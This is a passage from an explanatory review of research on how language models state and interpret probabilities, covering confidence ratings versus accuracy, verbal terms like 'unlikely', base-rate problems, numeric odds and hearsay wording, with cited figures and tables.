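This gap alone is weak evidence, because even an ideal estimate of correctness can produce it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates half its answers 90% likely to be correct and the other half 60%, and withholds the answers rated 60%. Its ratings predict which answers it withholds with an AUROC of 1, but they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many answers rated 60% are right and a few rated 90% are wrong.

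Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probability could predict, and tested whether the remainder predicted if the answer was correct or if the model would withhold it. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted withholding, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. The result was similar when the prompt no longer urged the model to be careful.

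Internal measurements in Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. Kumaran took the model's internal values just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding. These values predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66.

The ratings could still be sincere but mistaken estimates of correctness. For example, a model might wrongly treat questions about famous people as easy. It would then rate its answers highly and also give them to the user, so fame would link its ratings to its decisions without making the answers more accurate. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and people also bet on answers they are wrongly certain about. The practical problem for users is the same, because a high rating is a better predictor of whether the model will stand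 by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

### Overconfident about answers, cautious about events

A model can be overconfident about its own answers and still hedge about future events, because calibration depends on outcomes as well as on the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of its answers 95% confidence and each uncertain news event a 60% probability. If 80% of the answers are right and 80% of the events happen, its probabilities are too high for the answers and too low for the events.

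Question difficulty can have the same effect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading charts and on searching a folder of invented financial documents for answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on the charts, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 97%. On the documents its confidence was 98.5% but its accuracy was only 83%, so it was overconfident by about 16 points. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on the charts (89% confidence, 97% accuracy) and slightly overconfident on the documents (92% confidence, 89% accuracy). People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. The document test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, so the 16-point gap is probably too large.

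Models differ in how well calibrated they are on the same questions, so difficulty doesn't fully explain miscalibration. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was asked to name the author of a text, it stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident on the same task.

Forecasting questions also differ from quizzes in that someone else writes the claim, such as "the index will rise", and the model hasn't committed to it before stating a probability. Forecasting systems often average several runs, which moves the result toward 50%, whereas the quiz studies score single answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro has been tested on both forecasts and quizzes. Murphy found that adjusting its forecasts for calibration didn't clearly improve them, which suggests that they were about as extreme as they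 should have been overall. In Dai and Wang's quizzes, the same model was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it rated 100. The forecasts used web search and the quizzes didn't, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 were left. The model put its chance of settling each of these at 62% on average, but it settled only 9, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

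The way the model chose the problems probably widened this gap. It had to supply 100 conjectures even if it couldn't find that many promising ones, and anyone who lists only the problems they rate highly will include many they have overrated. Khaitan and colleagues call the result overconfidence, which fairly describes how the model judged its own ability. But 62% is also closer to 50% than 10% is, so a tendency to give forecasts near 50% would also have raised them.

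The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had assigned a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

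## Turning words such as "unlikely" into numbers

Unless someone asks for a number, a model usually expresses uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "possible". The reader then has to guess what probability the word stands for, and a model has to interpret such words when a user writes them. Since these words have no correct numerical value, researchers compare models' interpretations with people's.

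The usual human benchmark comes from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Most participants were students, physicians, other medical workers or science writers. For most expressions, the average interpretation varied only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

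### Eleven words and nineteen models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares this benchmark with answers from 19 models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to GPT-5.5. Each prompt contained one of 11 expressions, with no event or speaker attached, and instructions to answer with a single whole number on a scale where 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it definitely will. Each model answered ten times per expression.

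On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do. They gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" nearly fixed values close to 0%, 50% and 100%, so they don't avoid the ends of the scale when a word means 0% or 100%. People's averages were slightly less extreme, at 1% for "impossible" and 95% for "certain", but a few stray answers could cause that.

GPT-4, an older model, agreed with people at similar points on the probability scale. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave for such words with those given by 123 people in a survey. The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely".

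The 19 models rated most of the other words higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. But few people read "possible" as 37%, because some take it to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%. If the first group meant 5% and the second 50%, about seven in ten people would have to be in the second group to produce an average of 37%. A model's answer near 50% could therefore reflect a common reading of the word rather than hedging.

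### "Unlikely" plus "likely"

The researchers also added up the average values of words with opposite meanings.

| Pair | Models' total | People's total |
|---|---|---|
| "impossible" + "certain" | 99.9 | 98 |
| "very unlikely" + "very likely" | 95.7 | 93 |
| "improbable" + "probable" | 91.3 | 84 |
| "unlikely" + "likely" | 95.7 | 85 |

The percentages that models assign to "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96, compared with about 85 for people. Unlike the probabilities of an event and its opposite, these percentages don't have to add up to 100, because an event can be neither likely nor unlikely.

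Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that adding a negation such as "un-" puts the word about half as far from the opposite end. The human shortfall follows from this. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from the top. "Very likely" is then 15 points from the top, at 85%, and "unlikely" is 15 points from the bottom, at 15%. "Very unlikely" is 7.5%. The two pairs fall short of 100 by 15 and 7.5 points, almost exactly as in the table. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz likewise found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive expressions are generally closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. The models' numbers for the two words are closer to symmetric around 50%.

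The models rate both "unlikely" and "likely" higher than people do, by an average of about 5 points, so their totals are higher. A pull toward 50% doesn't explain this, because it would raise "unlikely" but lower "likely". That pull alone could reduce a shortfall of 15 points to 4 only by moving "unlikely" above 40%, far from the human value.

Negative words may shift upward more than positive ones, but the evidence is only suggestive. The difference averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, with a median of 0.9, and was borderline in two statistical tests (p = 0.05 and 0.067). Even if the difference is real, it amounts to every word shifting upward, plus a pull of only about 1 point toward the middle.

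The comparison also depends on which people are surveyed. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 members of the public what such phrases meant to them. "Unlikely" averaged 22 and "likely" 75, for a total of 97. When the phrases appeared in statements from American intelligence reports, the averages were 29 and 73, for a total of 102. Most participants had seen or been able to look up official number ranges earlier in the survey, though Wintle and colleagues found no sign that this changed their later answers. The models' total of 95.7 looks ordinary beside these totals, so some of the apparent difference between models and people may come from differences between older and newer surveys.

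### Asking for an explanation

In a second version of the test, the models had to give a reason as well as a number. Most models became more consistent in the number they gave each word, but the models disagreed more with one another, and their numbers were still higher than people's. The gap between negative and positive words narrowed in 13 of the 19 models.

Explaining may not have caused these changes. The prompt called for the number before the explanation, so a model that followed this order had already given its number when it began to explain. Models that reason before replying could still have considered the word's meaning before choosing a number.

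Some models' explanations showed that they had misunderstood the task. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes rated "impossible" at 50 because it had no further context, and in one reply it reversed the scale and answered 90. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1 after considering how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, were less consistent only on "possible". They may have been switching between the different meanings people give the word, but ten answers per model are too few to show whether the answers form two clusters.

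### From a number to a word and back

The round-trip test checks whether a model uses words the same way it interprets them. The model receives a number, such as 43, and gives a word or short phrase for it. In a separate query, it receives that phrase and gives a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers. The researchers drew 30 random numbers and ran the test on each one five times per model.

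A model with a small vocabulary makes some error even if it is perfectly consistent. Suppose its phrases can stand for only four values: 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. A starting number of 43 comes back as 37.5, an error of 5.5. Each value covers a range 25 points wide, so the average error is 6.25 points if every starting number is equally likely. With *k* evenly spaced values, each range is 100/*k* wide and the average error is a quarter of that, or 25/*k*. No other choice of *k* values gives a lower average error for equally likely starting numbers.

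| Model | Different numbers returned (*k*) | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models had an average error above 25, which is the error a model would get by answering 50 every time. Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over half of GPT-5.4's small error could come from its limited vocabulary. For erratic models, the calculated minimum is probably too low, because *k* also rises when a model gives the same phrase a different number each time.

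A small round-trip error shows that a model converts between words and numbers consistently, but not that people would understand its words. A model that converted 80% to "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 80% would have no round-trip error.

The test also does not show how far to trust such a word in a model's answer. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o include expressions of uncertainty when answering science questions, then fitted a value to each expression so that the values predicted whether the answers were right. "Very likely" got 0.36, compared with 0.85 in human surveys, and "almost certain" got 0.68, compared with 0.92.

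Duan and colleagues treat these values as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses. But the values were fitted to whether the answers were correct, so they are closer to measuring how reliable GPT-4o is when it uses a phrase. They also look unstable. "Likely" got exactly 0, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same value to three decimal places. The fit probably had few examples of each phrase.

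### When the model disbelieves the speaker

In ordinary text, a word like "probable" describes a claim, and the model may have its own view of that claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether that view changes how models read the word. They first used claims that readers couldn't check, such as that Maria's boss has two pets. They told 94 people and 10 models that Maria believes this is "likely" and asked them to estimate the probability from her point of view. Seven of the models were more likely to match a randomly chosen person's answer than another person was.

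Belem and colleagues then used trivia claims, half of them false. Someone who calls a claim "likely" expresses the same confidence whether or not the claim is true. Yet the six models that agreed best with people gave answers averaging 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. Nine of the ten models also showed the effect on 400 further claims, with differences of about 6 to 17 points. A small difference could be reasonable, because speakers tend to be surer of things that are true, but people's answers barely reflected this.

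Later tests, which used yes-or-no questions instead of numbers, found a related confusion. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), users stated a belief and then asked whether they held it. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. Nguyen and Salim gave the same kind of question to 10 open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), with 18 ways of expressing the belief. The correct answer was always yes. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe", and 50 points lower after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims than for true ones.

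Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. That would explain the reversal for "I seriously doubt", since doubting a false claim is correct. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four phrases including "I believe" and "I think", so the models could do the task. These results suggest that tests of isolated words, like those in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, may overstate how dependably models read real sentences. They don't show how much the number a current model gives for "possible" would change.

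### One word, two numbers

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. Suppose this model tells a patient that a drug is "likely" to relieve their pain, and another treatment works for 70% of patients. The patient reads "likely" as 65%, so they choose the other treatment and lower their chance of relief by 10 percentage points.

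The assistant can also misread the word "likely". If the patient says a doctor called the drug "likely" to work, and the doctor meant 65%, the assistant may read it as 80%. It would then recommend the drug over the treatment that works 70% of the time.

How often this misunderstanding happens depends on the reader. A patient who read "likely" as 75%, the average in Wintle and colleagues' survey, would have chosen the drug in the first case. But readings of "likely" in intelligence statements had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and readings of "unlikely" had one of 21, so two people can misunderstand each other in the same way. The example also assumes that the assistant's wording reflects a definite estimate. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), how confident a model sounds is only weakly related to how consistently it gives the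 same answer when asked repeatedly.

Writing the number beside the word helps readers interpret the word as intended. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's interpretations overlapped with the official ranges by 32% when they saw only the words and by 66% when the range followed in brackets. A link to a table of the ranges raised the overlap only to 39%.

The order of the word and the number matters too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food-safety document, describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" still tended to name outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. With "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one.

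## Base rates, counts and stated odds

Unlike the word "unlikely", some problems have a single correct number. The best-known example is about a medical test.

### The test problem, worked twice

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of people who don't (the false-positive rate). Someone chosen at random tests positive. How likely is it that they have the disease?

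In percentages, the chance that a random person is ill and tests positive is 90% of 1%, or 0.9%. The chance that they are healthy and test positive is 10% of 99%, or 9.9%. In total, 10.8% of people test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.9 divided by 10.8, or about 8.3%.

Stated in counts, the same problem involves 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Of those 100, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 990 test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, which is again 8.3%. The calculation is easier for a reader given 90 and 990, because those counts already include the base rate.

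If 10% of people have the disease, the answer rises to 50%, and if 30% have it, to 79.4%. Someone who neglects base rates moves their answer too little when the base rate changes, and log odds give a way to measure this. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 90/10, or 9, which adds 2.2 to the natural log odds:

log odds of the answer = log odds of the base rate + 2.2.

If stated probabilities are plotted against the correct ones, correct answers lie on a line with a slope of 1. When only the base rate changes between questions, someone who ignores it gives the same answer every time, so their slope is 0.

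| How someone answers | Answers at base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% | Slope | Added constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 8.3%, 50%, 79.4% | 1 | 2.2 |
| Always gives the hit rate | 90%, 90%, 90% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Gives the base rate half its proper weight | 47%, 75%, 85% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Works it out, then halves the log odds | 23%, 50%, 66% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Repeats the base rate | 1%, 10%, 30% | 1 | 0 |

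Base-rate neglect and hedging both lower the slope below 1. Only the added constant distinguishes a person who underweights the base rate from one who works out the right answer and then moves it toward 50%. A slope of 1 doesn't prove accuracy, because someone who ignores the test and repeats the base rate also has that slope.

### Doctors, students and early chatbots

In 1982 David Eddy described giving doctors a similar problem about breast cancer. The correct answer was just under 8%, but about 95 in 100 of them answered around 75%. People do much better when these problems give counts instead of percentages, though about half still get the answer wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students 15 such problems, and the students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with counts. According to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), 56% of answers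 were correct when Cosmides and Tooby used counts in a different medical problem.

Chatbots in 2023 handled base rates inconsistently. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at first used the right formula on a breast cancer problem whose correct answer was 7.7%. Google's Bard answered 10%, which was the prevalence of the disease, and both GPT models also gave 10% in some of the study's tests. Answering 10% ignores the patient's test result, which is the reverse of base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

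In a larger comparison, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 100 times on each of five cases from an earlier survey of 553 clinicians. Four cases described patients but gave no figures to calculate with, so the researchers judged the answers against ranges from medical research. The fifth was an artificial test problem with a correct answer of 2%.

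| Median estimate (%) | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3–9 | 8 | 50 |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 1–4 | 3 | 10 | 2–11 | 69 | 70 |
| Urinary infection | 0–1 | 26 | 20 | 0–8 | 90 | 80 |
| Artificial problem | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 95 |

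GPT-4 solved the artificial problem almost every time, while the typical clinician was off by 93 percentage points. With real patients, GPT-4 lost most of its advantage over clinicians in estimates made after a positive test. Its only good estimate in those cases was 8% for breast cancer, which is also the answer to Eddy's much-reprinted problem, so GPT-4 may have memorized it.

In the heart case, GPT-4 started from a sensible base rate of 3% but raised its estimate to 69% after a positive result. That multiplies the odds by about 72, whereas the reference ranges imply a factor of 2 or 3. Its median estimate also rose to 5% after a negative result, which should have lowered it. These errors don't look like hedging. GPT-4 could do the calculation when given the figures, but it badly overestimated how informative a real test is.

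### Test problems that current models solve

Jhang gave newer models problems involving a test, as part of the preprint that also covers conjunctions, anchoring, hindsight and default options. Each of the 20 new scenarios appeared with all three base rates above, in both percentages and counts out of 10,000. Half the problems used the earlier test, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, and half used one with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate. The models gave either one answer or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged.

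| Model | Slope with percentages | Slope with counts | Average error, one answer (points) | Average error, five weighted estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.008 |
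| gpt-oss-120b | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.002 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.669 |

The slopes are for single answers, and the errors are for the percentage version. An average error of 0.002 is what rounding the correct answers to two decimal places would produce, so counts couldn't reduce it further.

Before collecting the main data, Jhang preregistered four tests of base-rate neglect. But in a trial run, every answer from every model fell within a point of the correct one, so the plan's rules excluded the tests. The figures in the table are therefore descriptive.

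The largest error came from Sonnet when it had to give five estimates, where its slope with percentages fell to 0.94. The spread among those estimates explains the drop better than mild base-rate neglect does, because Sonnet gave the right answer when asked for only one. Its five estimates typically spread about 7 points around their average, even though the problem has one exact answer, and near the ends of the scale such a spread pulls the average toward the middle. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number all five times, so it lost no accuracy.

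### The same problem inside a story

Jhang then put the figures into short stories and tested five models on them. The experiment was exploratory, with no preregistered tests. gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was off by an average of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The other four models ran without a reasoning stage, and their average errors were 6 points for Gemma 4 26B, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 and 33 for Qwen3-8B. Of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers, 14 matched one of the percentages in the story.

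A model that made almost no errors on plainly stated problems made very large ones on stories. The stories may have hidden the structure of the problem, but a change in the instructions for answering may also have contributed. In the earlier experiment, the models only had to put their answer on the last line, so they could write out the calculation first. Asking for the arithmetic step by step nearly removed the error in a later test, which suggests that writing out the calculation matters.

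That result comes from one of two follow-ups that Jhang preregistered separately. Both used four models without a reasoning stage: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6.

One follow-up tested coarser scales. In the exploratory experiment, Qwen3-8B had made smaller errors and repeated the story's numbers less often on a scale from 0 to 13 than on one from 0 to 100. In the preregistered test, however, coarser scales made answers less accurate across the four models. Scales ending at 13 and 15 each raised the average error by 6.8 points when the problem gave percentages, and by 8.2 and 11.5 points, respectively, when it gave counts.

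Rounding can't explain all of this. Even if a model used only whole numbers, rounding on a scale from 0 to 13 would move an answer by at most 3.8 percentage points. The models probably also made mistakes converting to the unfamiliar scale, where 8.3% becomes 1.08. Dai and Wang's finding that a scale from 0 to 20 improved confidence ratings therefore doesn't carry over to problems with a calculated answer.

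The coarser scales made no clear difference to copying when Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and compared them with the problem's figures. The scales reduced the share of replies containing a percentage copied directly from the problem from 31% to about 1%, but most percentages are too large to fit on a scale that ends at 13.

The other follow-up compared four ways of asking, using both test problems and simpler problems where the task is to find the overall rate from the success rates of two groups.

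| Average error, in points | Test problems | Two-group problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Arithmetic step by step | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for weights increased the error on both kinds of problem. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the error changed by only about 0.05 points. The increase therefore came from the estimates themselves, which were worse when the models were also asked for weights. On two-group problems, several weighted estimates still had a lower error than a single answer, but most of that advantage came from Gemma.

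Telling a model to rewrite a problem in counts is also different from rewriting it for the model. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), chatbots were asked to use Gigerenzer's counts on a puzzle about a hidden card. Google's Gemini mentioned "100 scenarios" but kept using percentages, and reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle correctly with the standard formula, and then again with 1,000 cases.

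### Estimating how many

People overestimate small shares of a population, which *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026) describes as well documented for racial minorities and immigrants in Europe and the United States. Prejudice or news coverage could cause this, but so could a tendency to guess too close to 50%. In Costello and Watts' noise model, a person who misreads 8% of their memories will estimate that a group making up 5% of the population makes up about 12%, and will underestimate large shares for the same reason.

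There seems to be no published test of whether language models' estimates of population shares follow this pattern. The nearest evidence is the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a small model's predicted count of future heads barely changed with the record of past flips, so it was bound to be too high after some records and too low after others. The largest model didn't have this problem.

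A related error arises when a model never estimates the share directly. Companies often have a model label thousands of items one by one and then count the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates how labelling mistakes change the total. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it will accept 60% of all answers (45% that are correct and 15% that are wrong). If 95% are correct, it will accept only 87%. The formula is the same as in the noise model, but with separate error rates for "yes" and "no". With these rates, the errors pull the measured share toward 75% rather than 50%.

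This error is easy to correct. People label a sample of the items to find the model's two error rates, then solve the formula for the true percentage. In the example, subtracting 30 points from the reported 60% and dividing by 0.6 gives the true 50%.

### Choosing at stated odds

GPT-4o could describe a 70–30 split to Jang and colleagues but always picked the likelier option. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The researchers gave models sentences such as one in which Tommy takes a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and read the token probabilities for the colour. Red should get 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

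Across 165,000 marble problems, GPT-4o's token probabilities were off by about 28 percentage points on average. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour would have been off by about 11 points, less than any of the 12 models. Word order also affected some models' answers. When the sentence listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini gave purple nearly all the probability, whatever the numbers were. When white came first, it chose the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 cases.

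Newer models behave similarly. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Lovering's employer, Kensho, found that GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the one listed first. GPT-5.2 was tested with reasoning off because OpenAI releases its token probabilities only in that mode.

Lovering and colleagues call these probabilities uncalibrated, but that depends on whether the model should imitate the draw or guess its result, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. If 70 of 100 marbles are red, always guessing "red" is right 70% of the time, while guessing "red" on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In either case, the model should not follow the order of the words.

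In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six 2026 models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and another otherwise. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, a model that followed the instruction would have chosen the less likely one about 166 times in 960. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times. People tend to err the other way. In guessing games where always picking the more likely option works best, they often spread their choices to match the odds.

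Foster then let the models request random numbers. Haiku, Luna and Gemini now chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times, close to the ideal 166. To use a random number this way, a model has to compare it with the stated probability, so the models could already apply the stated odds and had lacked only a source of randomness.

Showing a model its previous choices brought the proportions closer to the requested probabilities but made the choices predictable. Gemma 4 was told to pick a letter with a probability of one third in 48 runs of ten choices each, and it picked the letter exactly three times in 44 of the runs. Random choice would produce that count in about 12 runs.

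Foster also had the models play a game in which a player must be unpredictable to avoid being exploited. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, Gemma 4 worked out the right mixture of moves in all 16 of its replies but then argued for a single move, and its choice was nearly certain. In one reply it explained, "But since I have to pick one".

The practical harm appears only over many choices. Lovering and colleagues imagine an assistant that recommends the same restaurant to everyone in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. No single user gets bad advice, but the other restaurants lose their customers. In medicine, someone might mistake a model's token probability for a diagnosis for the patient's chance of having the disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns against this in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

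When models choose numbers, they can show the opposite habits from when they state probabilities. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models pick when a user asks for any number from 1 to some limit. Chat models almost never chose 1 or the limit, and they avoided round numbers. When the same kind of model states its confidence, it favours round numbers and often writes 100.

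## Changes in wording and answer format

Two questions about the same event should get the same probability if the evidence is the same. But new wording can change the evidence, and then the probability should change too. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (October 2026), Jhang tested such a change by presenting a new fact either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said".

### A fact learned and a fact heard

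Each of the 240 test cases has a photo caption, a statement about the scene, and two extra sentences written by people, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and passers-by holding umbrellas suggest rain until the reader learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. The models first gave a probability without either sentence. In separate calls, the prompt included one of the sentences, introduced by "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

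The study measures how far a model's answers move in the right direction, on average. If a model answers 60% at first, 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one, it has moved 20 and 30 points, or 25 on average. This is half the gap between 80 and 30, so the first answer doesn't affect the result.

When told they had "learned" the fact, all 15 configurations (models with particular settings) moved their probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. The wording "someone said that" reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them, but made no clear difference for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Two configurations answered all 240 cases, and the others answered 120.

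Some reduction is reasonable, because speakers can be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a festival, and the probability of rain is 50% if there is a festival and 90% if there isn't. The initial probability of rain is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%. Someone who learns that there is a festival should lower this to 50%. Someone who only hears a remark that there is one, and now thinks a festival is 80% likely, should lower it to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. The second drop is 28 points instead of 36, a reduction of 22%. The reductions in the 13 configurations were between about 11% and 37%, which would be reasonable for a fairly reliable speaker. However, the prompts don't identify the speaker, so no single reduction is correct.

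People also discount what they hear, sometimes by much more. In a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, a net of about 23% of readers moved toward an article's opinion when they trusted its source, compared with about 7% when they didn't. But the readers who distrusted the source knew who it was and had a reason to distrust it, whereas attributing a claim to "someone" gives no such reason.

### Hearsay that moves the answer the wrong way

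An answer that moves in the opposite direction is harder to defend. In the festival example, a listener should go above 86% only if the remark makes a festival less likely than the original 10%. Even a listener certain that there was no festival could go no higher than 90%.

Some models went much further. One caption described two college football players, and the weakening sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B gave the statement about them 80% at first, 0% after "learning" the players' age, and 100% after "someone said" it. A reader could reasonably dismiss the remark, which should leave the answer near 80%. The three numbers are coherent only if there was initially a 20% chance that the college players were 10 years old and the remark proved that they weren't.

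Jhang suggests that models may have learned people's conversational habit of saying "someone said so" when they doubt a claim themselves. Another possibility is that the model reasons about the act of speaking rather than the fact. The study didn't test either explanation.

Wrong-way movements became more common under hearsay in all seven configurations for which the study reports them:

| Model | Strengthening fact: learned / heard | Weakening fact: learned / heard | Wrong-way movements: learned / heard |
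|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 / +15.0 | −21.3 / −18.3 | 14.6% / 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 / +4.7 | −25.6 / −25.7 | 16.3% / 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 / +23.3 | −24.7 / −16.5 | 9.2% / 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 / +16.1 | −17.3 / −17.2 | 16.3% / 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 / +24.0 | −18.6 / −13.9 | 7.9% / 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | +26.9 / +25.5 | −26.4 / −19.6 | 6.2% / 9.2% |
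| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | +27.9 / +24.9 | −28.7 / −23.5 | 5.0% / 7.9% |

The increases are small. In GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, the number of wrong-way movements rose from 22 to 28 out of 240. Random variation could explain part of the rise, because when the average movement is smaller, the same amount of variation pushes more answers past the starting point. When the two smallest models in the table, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, got an identical prompt twice, their answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. Some wrong-way movements may not be errors. In a check done for the original dataset, human reviewers judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening. But this affects both wordings equally, so it can't explain the increase.

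The table also shows that the models don't discount all remarks equally. OLMo gave much less weight to strengthening remarks and full weight to weakening ones, whereas Sol and Sonnet mainly discounted the weakening ones. A listener who simply distrusts anonymous remarks should discount both kinds.

### One estimate or five

In the same study, Jhang compared a single probability with the average of five, each weighted by how likely the model thought that estimate was. Jhang counted how often answers were 5% or less, or 95% or more, not just exactly 0% or 100%.

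These near-endpoint answers became rarer in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most configurations, the models also responded less to new facts.

| Model | Near-endpoint answers: one estimate / five | Movement after a learned fact, in points: one estimate / five |
|---|---|---|
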